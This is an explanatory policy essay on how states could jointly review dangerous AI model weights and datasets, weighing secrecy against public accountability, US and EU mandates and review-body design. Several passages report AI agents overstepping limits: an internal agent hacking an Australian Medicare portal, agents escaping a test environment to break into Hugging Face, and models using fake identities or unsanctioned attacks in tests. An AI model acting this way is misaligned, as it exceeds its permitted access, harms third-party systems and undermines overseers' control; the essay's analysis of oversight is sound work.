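# Reviewing dangerous AI models and datasets on behalf of several states: secrecy and public accountability

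## What is reviewed, and why secrecy and accountability conflict

International review of dangerous AI artifacts means examining, on behalf of several states, AI models and datasets that may be too harmful to publish. An AI artifact here is a model's weights or a dataset, either of which people can store, copy and use. As of December 2026, no intergovernmental body appears to have a general power to inspect the weights of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), though the European Union comes closest with its AI Act. Some governments have asked for steps toward such a power. Such reviews are difficult because reviewers must keep the artifact secret, while the public in every participating state has good reason to ask what the reviewers did with it.

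The review body is the organisation that examines the artifact, and its member states are the states on whose behalf it acts. A reviewer is a person who examines the artifact for the review body. The holder is the company, laboratory or agency that has the artifact. The host state is the state with jurisdiction over the holder. Its courts can order the holder to admit reviewers, which other states' courts usually cannot do.

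### Model weights and datasets

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers. Training starts from more or less random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the program that calculates with them predicts text or completes tasks well. The final values are the model weights, also called parameters. The program itself is short and its design is mostly public, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the company that developed it cannot close an account or apply filters. They can also alter the model, and a little further training is often enough to remove the refusals that the company trained into it.

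A dataset is a collection of records, such as texts, images, genetic sequences or laboratory measurements, that developers use to train or test models. It can be dangerous because of a few records, such as a working recipe for making a virus more contagious, or because records that are harmless individually have been gathered in a form from which a model can learn something dangerous. Safety work also produces hazardous data. For example, a set of questions that tests whether a model can help build a weapon could, with the answers attached, help someone start building one.

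Arms inspectors have long experience with dangerous secrets, but mostly with secrets about physical objects. A warhead is in one place and contains scarce material, and if somebody steals it, the owner has one fewer and can try to get it back. A thief who copies a file of model weights leaves the original unchanged, so the holder may never notice. The copy is perfect and easy to duplicate, and no government could confirm that it had recovered every copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives this as one reason to check computing hardware instead, since chips are physical things that a state can restrict, whereas data and algorithms are "easily copied and shared". But counting chips gives only a rough idea of how large a model somebody could train. Someone has to examine the finished model to learn whether it can help design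 a pathogen. This access is riskier than access to a warhead, because an inspector who gets too close to a warhead may learn something about its design, but a reviewer who leaves with the weights has the complete model.

In an invented case, seven member states have set up a body to review a model and a dataset. The model, held by a company in one of those states, has one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so its weights take up 1 terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. Copying those 8 trillion bits at one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. The dataset has 40 million records, of which 400, or one in 100,000, are hazardous. If each record is a page of text, those 400 would fit in an email attachment.

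### How states keep secrets

States classify information by marking it with a level based on how much damage its disclosure would do to the state. Many use some version of confidential, secret and top secret. The level determines, for example, which rooms may hold a document and which networks may carry it. A company's model weights normally have no such marking. They are a trade secret, and a state needs a legal basis to treat them as a state secret. However, if a government tests the model, officials may classify the test report while the company continues to sell the model.

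A security clearance is a state's finding that a particular person may see information up to a particular level. Officials decide after looking into the person's finances, criminal record, foreign contacts and so on, which can take months. Each state issues its own clearances and generally accepts another state's only under an agreement between the two. The seven states in the invented case would therefore have seven vetting systems and, most likely, different views on whose citizens are a risk.

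Under the need-to-know rule, a person may see an item only if they have the required clearance and need that item for their work. A reviewer who tests the model's hacking skills does not need the 400 hazardous records, so they may not see them, whatever their clearance. The rule limits how much one disloyal or careless person can give away. It also means that few people see any one piece of work, so few can notice a mistake in it.

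Under originator control, a state that receives classified information may pass it on only with the consent of the state that supplied it. States share secrets more readily on those terms, but in a body with many members, a single report can require several consents. Suppose the report on the trillion-parameter model draws on intelligence from three of the seven states. The other four governments can read all of it only if the three suppliers agree. A parliament that wants to read it needs the same three consents, at least two of them from governments that its voters did not elect.

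### Four demands on a review body

People who call for outside scrutiny of AI tend to ask for several things at once. These demands should be considered separately, because a body can meet one and fail the rest. For example, seven excellent scientists who answered to nobody would meet only the demand for independence.

Independent review means that the reviewers reach their own judgement from their own access, without instructions from the holder or the host state. Secrecy can undermine this independence through security clearance. In the invented case, the host state might refuse to clear the one biologist whom a rival member state has nominated, citing national security and giving no details, as states usually do. Everyone left on the team would then be someone the host state had approved. The other six governments could not tell whether it had kept out a spy or the person most likely to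 find a problem.

Procedural transparency means that outsiders can see which tests the reviewers ran, what result would have counted as dangerous, and who decided. It does not require publishing the findings, but parts of the procedure are sensitive too. If the review body publishes its test questions, the holder can train the model to pass them, and a malicious reader gets a list of what to ask for. But outsiders cannot tell a hard test from an easy one if the questions are withheld. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief calls the wider problem the "transparency-security tradeoff". It is most acute where basic facts, such as the location or capacity of a computing site, would reveal other strategic information.

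Democratic accountability means that elected representatives and courts can question the review body's decisions and change its powers or budget. A review report will probably have a public summary and a closed annex that only cleared readers may see. Suppose the summary contains only the conclusion that the model is too dangerous to release, and all the reasons are in the annex. A member of parliament without clearance then votes on the next year's budget without knowing whether the decision was sound. A colleague who has read the annex would commit a crime by explaining the reasons to voters.

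Protection against abuse means guarding against misconduct by the review body itself. Its staff could copy the weights for their home governments, or its members could declare a competitor's model dangerous to keep it off the market. The usual remedy is an overseer, a cleared person or body that checks the review body, but each overseer also adds to the number of people who could leak. Limiting information to those who need to know it hides misconduct from the colleagues best placed to notice it. An employee who sees a misuse of the 400 records may be unable to prove it without disclosing something about them.

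Review depends on some secrecy, because a holder that expects leaks will resist every inspection, and then there is no review to hold accountable. The practical problem is to work out how much secrecy the model or dataset needs, and to keep secrecy from extending to information that is only embarrassing.

### Why one state's review may not satisfy the others

Each host state could instead review the artifacts on its own territory and tell the others the result, which would be cheaper. A 2026 incident in Australia suggests why other states might not be satisfied with that. It involved an AI agent, a model that takes actions with software tools instead of only answering questions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the events through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which an Australian minister released in November at a senator's request.

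The US company OpenAI had assigned research on medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

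Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public on 23 September. He said that, at that stage, the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

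Much of the problem was slow notification, some of it inside the Australian government, and a strict duty to report incidents would have helped more than any inspection of weights. A review that looked only at models awaiting release would also have missed an internal agent. But notification alone can't establish whether the model was inclined to do the same thing elsewhere, or whether OpenAI's corrections would hold. Australian specialists could examine the portal and confirm the vulnerability themselves, but the model belongs to a foreign company. Australia's parliament could obtain its own officials' emails but had no similar power over the model.

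Suppose the United States had examined the agent under its own review framework. The examiners would have put American concerns first, because a host state cares about its own networks and may also want the company to prosper or want the model's abilities for its own agencies. If they classified the results, Australia might have received a conclusion without the evidence. That could be enough for a close ally, since allied governments routinely act on each other's intelligence, but it would be much less useful to a state that regards the host as a rival. Greater distrust between states therefore strengthens the case for a shared review body, but also makes one harder to run.

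### What governments and companies have asked for

The broadest request from governments so far is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of Finland put online on 21 September. Leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by the next day, when the Dutch government published it. They ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators, but do not say whether that access includes the weights. They ask governments and regional organisations for common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. They ask UN member states only to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification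 and convene states when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are on the list of signatories. As of 22 September 2026, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The list therefore lacked the two countries with the most advanced models, the United States and China.

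On 23 September, at France's invitation, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The Medicare breach was not the summer's only incident. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions over five days.

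Judging by Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the invited speakers wanted rather different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closest to describing a review body. He proposed evaluation and verification systems through which states could assess frontier models and check each other's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities. The scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face objected to companies keeping ever more capable systems entirely private, and suggested requiring them to share full records of what their agents do.

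The United States opposed any new global structure. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with such a structure, and that Washington wanted its allies to share in the benefits, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to the Chinese news agency report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) noted that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, though at the Council its ambassador also warned against technological cliques and promoted open-source models. Any state can download and test a model whose weights are public, so secrecy does not prevent review, but by then it is too late to withhold the model.

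The American objection matters most in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic are both US companies, and without US cooperation a review body would see only what such companies chose to show it. It could still review models from its member states.

Two later developments are narrower than the September requests. After a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI due in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). On 9 November, the leaders of nine states signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) together with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. France, Japan and the United Kingdom joined this time, but the United States and China did not. The developers promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where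 appropriate", and policy makers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration gives no one the power to inspect weights. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, but did not settle who decides which findings are sensitive.

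## Writing the mandate: which artifacts, what powers, what outcomes

A review body's mandate is the legal text, usually a treaty or a statute, that sets out what the body may examine and what it may do with its findings. Its drafters must decide what starts a review, who can compel the holder of the model or dataset to cooperate, how long a review may take, and which decisions may end it. The United States and the European Union made these choices very differently in their current mandates, and only the European mandate provides for reviews on behalf of more than one state.

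### What starts a review

The most familiar trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the previous US federal threshold and the one in California's bill SB 1047 were both 10²⁶. Developers often estimate training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. If the company in the invented case trained its one-trillion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the American thresholds.

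A developer can calculate this number before training starts, and inspectors can compare it with records of the hardware. But it is "a screen, not a definition of risk", as De Mooy puts it. Developers can arrange their work to stay under the threshold, better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a little further training can add a dangerous skill without raising the total much. The number also doesn't apply to datasets, because they aren't trained, so the 400 hazardous records would escape review wherever the drafters set the threshold.

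A capability trigger applies when a model reaches a set score on tests of skills such as hacking or virology. It can catch a small model that specialised training has made dangerous. However, somebody has to test every plausible model to find out which ones need review, and the holder can't find out until the model exists. The score also depends on how hard the testers tried.

Drafters could instead require a review before anyone publishes a model's weights. A review can't prevent copying after that point, so the rule would suit a body with few staff. But it would not cover internal models, such as the agent in the Medicare breach, or models that companies sell as online services without publishing the weights.

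An incident provides better evidence than any test, but by then the harm has happened. And it can trigger a review only if someone reports it, which OpenAI was slow to do in the Medicare case.

Lastly, a member state could refer an artifact that it is worried about. Referral covers dangers that the drafters did not foresee, and it works as well for datasets as for models. It is also the easiest trigger to abuse, since a government could refer a foreign competitor's model just before its launch. The AI Act gives a similar role to a panel of independent scientific experts, which can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. Before acting on a state's referral, a review body could require such a panel to find some evidence of danger.

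None of these triggers is good enough alone, but drafters can combine a public screen with a secret test. De Mooy points to a precedent in US export controls, which for decades have included published thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. In a review body's mandate, the public screen might cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, any smaller model further trained on pathogen data, and any dataset containing listed kinds of record. Holders would have to report all of these. Reviewers would then run a short secret test to decide which artifacts needed a full review. A company would know in advance that its model would be tested, but would not know which answers to train the model to give.

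The screen has to be wide, so it will delay many harmless models by days or weeks. Its thresholds will also go out of date. Amending a treaty can take years, because each state has to ratify the amendment, so the thresholds belong in an annex that the member states can change by vote.

### Compulsion, deadlines and decisions

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but normally not the companies inside them. To compel a holder of a model or dataset, the mandate must therefore oblige each member state to pass a law that penalizes holders for refusing to admit reviewers. Without such laws, the body needs each holder's consent, and the companies with the most to hide can refuse.

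Holders will want a deadline, because a review without one amounts to a ban that nobody has to justify. De Mooy proposes a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its reasons. This seems right for a model offered as a service, since the company can still switch it off later, but it is a poor rule for publishing weights, which nobody can recall. Drafters could let a service launch when the deadline passes but keep weights unpublished until the body has decided. In both cases, time should count toward the deadline only while reviewers have the access they asked for, or a holder could use up the time by delaying access.

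The mandate should also list the only decisions the body may make. De Mooy suggests five: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. The body would have to give written reasons for each decision, tied to published standards. In the invented case, it might let the company offer its model with filters against biological questions and publish the dataset without the 400 records.

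A closed list rules out demands unrelated to danger. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, worried that a US administration could secretly dictate what a model may say as a condition of releasing it. In a body with seven member states, any of the seven governments might try to do the same.

### A voluntary mandate: Executive Order 14409

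President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, US agencies measure the hacking ability of AI models in a classified process and set a threshold. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and defence, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", a select group with early access. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence.

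The trigger is therefore a secret measure of a single capability. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review period is too short to find the risks. Trump could hardly have made review compulsory by executive order alone. That would have required either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, as the legal journal Just Security explained.

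Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) asked that day whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which any review body that wants to examine American models needs to know.

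The secrecy is also uneven. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that have read the rules are large ones, while open-source developers were largely left out. Another objection is that the NSA Director both sets the standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they take no money from the developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

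Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received an export control directive on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

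The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, which had turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government has published no evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the alarm was justified. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold.

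On 26 June the government let some US companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The shutdown lasted 19 days, counting the first and last.

OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, at the government's request, and received clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress concluded that the voluntary system had become licensing in practice, because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI probably took that into account, but nobody outside the company can be sure how much it mattered.

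The most awkward part of the directive for an international body is its ban on access by foreign nationals. Anthropic said that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. If a multinational team had been examining the model on 12 June, every member without US nationality would have lost access that evening unless the government made an exception. The mandate therefore needs each host state's promise to exempt accredited reviewers from its export controls.

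De Mooy proposed five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the American framework. They work for any mandate:

1. What makes a model subject to review?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong?
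5. What will the public learn, and when?

The executive order does badly on these. Developers know the 30-day maximum, but not when the 30 days start or what happens when they end. In August, roughly 100 organisations had early access under unpublished criteria. The order provides for neither appeals by developers nor public reports, and the administration had reportedly told the US testing centre to stop publishing its own. De Mooy would allow secrecy for specific technical findings but not for the existence, duration or outcome of a review. A body acting for several states also has to settle how much of each result every member government will see.

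### A compulsory mandate: the EU AI Act

The AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, compel companies to cooperate. It does so through its AI Office, whose enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as three steps:

- **Documents (Article 91).** The office can demand technical documentation and other information from any provider, meaning a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market.
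- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, or the scientific panel has raised an alert, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API (a connection for sending queries to a model) or other technical means, including source code.
- **Measures (Article 93).** The office can require the provider to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

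Under the EU AI Act, fines for providers of general-purpose AI models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, so a company might argue that the Commission may query its model but not inspect the weights. The Commission would then have to show that the article's phrase "technical means" covers access to them.

The EU AI Act's trigger already combines several tests. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, and it has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Act is weaker on timing, because it requires the Commission to give the provider a date for opening access but sets no deadline for the Commission to finish its evaluation.

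Article 78 of the Act, on confidentiality, requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests, and lets them demand only the data they strictly need. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. It would need one, for example, to send Australian regulators its confidential evaluation of an American model, even if the findings were alarming.

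Article 2 of the EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers the civilian use of a model sold to both the public and an army. It does not cover a model that serves only an intelligence agency, though foreign governments may worry more about that model. Article 2 also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the summer's hacking incidents had raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. A new mandate could avoid this problem by applying from a model's first internal use rather than its first sale.

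All these powers were in force by December 2026, and the Commission had used the first, the power to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

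No evaluation under Article 92 appears to have become public. An open letter in November urged EU leaders to make sure evaluations followed the questions. On 27 November the AI Office was still inviting ideas for a January workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

Four months is a short time, and the European Commission planned to compel companies only where technical dialogue was not sufficient. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such dialogue the Commission's "first tool of choice". Capacity may also matter. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

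Even an inspector with full access to a model could be judging it by the company's own definition of "safe". Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies still decide for themselves what the word means and when to stop testing, and that no one makes them disclose those decisions.

### Inspecting models or certifying regulators

The Commission can give orders to companies because EU members have already granted the union lawmaking powers and accepted a common court. States without such a union have to choose a different form.

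A central inspectorate would employ its own reviewers and send them to whoever holds the model or dataset. All member states would then rely on the same evidence from one team, which Australia lacked after the Medicare breach. Host states would be hard to persuade, because each would be giving foreigners access to some of its most valuable technology. The United States has already rejected any new global structure.

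Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive form in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions instead of companies or models. It would set minimum standards and audit whether each state's own regulator applied them. Certified states would enforce the system by refusing imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise air safety, and the United States restricts airlines based in countries that fail a separate US assessment.

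Under certification, the weights stay in the host state and national regulators do the testing, so host states give up much less. But the other members get less assurance, because an auditor can confirm that a regulator has competent staff and sound procedures but can't confirm that it reached the right answer about a particular model. Certification does not help the seven states in the invented case much if they distrust the host state's motives rather than its competence. Trade sanctions are also weakest against the states that matter most, the United States and China, because few countries could do without their AI. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

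The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that considers superintelligent AI likely to be catastrophic. Aaron Scher and colleagues published it in 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt AI development rather than review its products. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those from 10²² up to that limit. The model in the invented case would be 60 times over the limit.

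The draft would gather AI chips into declared facilities where inspectors could check their use. States could also request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place where they suspect a violation. Both the requesting state and the inspected state would have to approve the inspectors. This protects the inspected state from spies, but also lets it delay the inspection.

The draft would create a division to receive intelligence from governments and reports from whistleblowers. This division would have to protect commercial and state secrets. Inspectors would pass on only information relevant to compliance. States would also promise not to obstruct each other's satellites and similar means of surveillance.

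Drafters of a review body could borrow much of this, particularly the challenge inspection. They should be careful with the secrecy articles, which impose duties on inspectors with little explanation of how to carry them out. MIRI's inspectors also have an easier task, because they mainly need to find out whether a large training run took place, not what the finished model can do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

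### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Many proposals for a central inspectorate take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The agency, founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need a similar agency. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House replied that year with *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*.

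One objection to the comparison with the IAEA is that the agency counts physical things. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh, seal and film the material. No inspector could account for copies of a model's weights that way. States also don't agree on what makes a model dangerous, whereas everyone knew what a nuclear explosion was.

An AI review body would also face different politics from the IAEA. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their nuclear weapons and the others accepted inspection. The IAEA therefore does most of its checking in countries without nuclear weapons and does not routinely verify warheads. The AI body would have to start with the countries that have the most advanced models and ask them for the kind of access that nuclear powers have never given the IAEA.

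Defenders of the analogy reply that AI also has a countable material, advanced chips, which few companies can make. They add that the IAEA gained its present powers over time. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and in 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement for wider access. A weak AI body might gain powers in the same way. The IAEA's practice also shows that national authorities can keep accounts of nuclear material while international inspectors check them.

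The reply is fairly convincing for a treaty like MIRI's, which limits training and can rely on counting chips. It is much less convincing for examining finished models, because counting chips cannot replace that work. Slow growth is also less reassuring for AI than it was for uranium, since six years passed between the discovery in Iraq and the new agreement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably a better guide on who submits to inspection. It bans the weapons for all its members, including the great powers, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants in the United States as well as in smaller countries.

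## Choosing members, staff and funding so that the body is independent

A review body is independent if nobody with a stake in its findings can influence them. The holder has a stake because an unfavorable report can stop a launch. The host state may want its company to succeed, or want to keep the model's abilities for its own agencies. The other member states may have companies that compete with the holder.

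The body is independent of the company that holds the model when the company cannot choose the reviewers, shut them out or edit their report, and when their pay does not depend on pleasing the company. It is independent of the host state when that state's government cannot reject reviewers at will or tell the company to withhold the model. It is independent of the other member states when no government can give orders to the reviewers it nominated or vote down a finding it dislikes.

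A rule that protects the body from one of these parties can expose it to another. Suppose the seven states in the invented case fund the body and forbid it from taking money from companies. If they split the cost by size of economy, the host state might pay 45% of the budget and could cripple the body by missing one payment. If the states charge the company for each review instead, the host state loses that power, but the body depends on the company's money.

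### How the UK AI Security Institute lost access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has skilled staff and public money, so AI companies have no hold over its budget. Bloomberg has described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). But the companies control its access to their models before release, because they submit them for testing voluntarily.

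On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The British government responded mildly, with the Cabinet Office saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that others saw a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers.

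On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier, Kelly noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, Stan reported, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

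The White House then let American developers give AISI early access again, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The reports did not make clear whether Anthropic then handed over Mythos 5.1.

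It is also unclear why Anthropic withheld that model. Butcher wrote that the White House had prompted the decision. That may be right, since the US official said the request was standing policy for every new frontier model. But AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, so either the policy had exceptions or OpenAI did not follow it.

A more worrying possibility is that Anthropic was punishing AISI for a critical report. In July, AISI had found that the earlier Mythos 5 used fake identities during a cyber test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic gave no reason for leaving AISI out and did not link the decision to those findings. Nothing published shows retaliation. AISI also doesn't seem to have softened its reports to regain favour. On 28 September, four days after news of the White House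 request, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Whatever the cause, AISI's budget and expertise were not enough to secure access. The companies had no obligation to provide it, so a request from the US government was enough to threaten AISI's work. A minister's lobbying apparently solved the problem this time, but a state on worse terms with the United States could hardly count on that.

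The holder and the host state may also want different things. Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that by July the US administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When the government asked OpenAI to limit a release in June, chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The review therefore needs both a willing holder and a promise from the host state not to obstruct it.

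The American request had a reasonable basis. A model that is good at finding software flaws may find them in US government systems, and officials would want to fix those flaws before foreign testers learn of them. A mandate could give the host state a fixed head start of, say, two weeks. Under the September request, Britain had to wait until the US government had finished testing, however long that took.

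AISI is also a directorate of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This may not matter to Britain's allies, but if AISI acted for all seven states in the invented case, six of them would be relying on officials who answer to the British government.

### Delegates, experts and seconded staff

States can send delegates, who speak and vote on their government's instructions, or appoint experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Delegates can commit their governments, so their decisions are more likely to have an effect. But a delegate whose government has decided that a rival's model is dangerous will vote that way whatever the tests found. Experts are more credible on technical questions, though governments can ignore them more easily.

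The International Atomic Energy Agency uses both government delegates and independent staff. A board of 35 member states makes the political decisions, while the agency's staff may not take instructions from any government. An AI review body could divide the work the same way. Delegates would set the budget and decide whether to restrict a model, and experts would assess what the model can do. The experts should sign their findings, and the delegates should not vote on them.

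The body can hire its reviewers permanently or take them on secondment, where a government or company lends an employee for a year or two and often keeps paying the salary. Secondment is the quickest way to build a team, because few people can test a frontier model and those who can earn far more at AI companies than a public body could pay. Specialists lent by a government may also already have security clearances.

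Seconded reviewers will return to an employer who decides their next promotion and may ask what they saw. After governments used seconded UN inspectors for spying in Iraq in the 1990s, the UN employed the successor body's inspectors directly. Secondment to an AI review body seems acceptable for writing tests or building secure computers, but people who examine model weights or sign the findings should be the body's own employees.

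Permanent staff can fall behind, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, normally limits service to seven years. The limit makes room for newcomers from more countries, but it also forces out experienced inspectors. An AI review body would probably lose less from such a limit, since much of what a reviewer knew seven years earlier would be out of date.

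### The host state's right to refuse a reviewer

Host states will insist on some right to refuse a named reviewer, because a reviewer might be a spy. Without that right, few states would give foreigners access to a model's weights. But an unlimited right would let a host state reject candidates until it got the reviewers it wanted.

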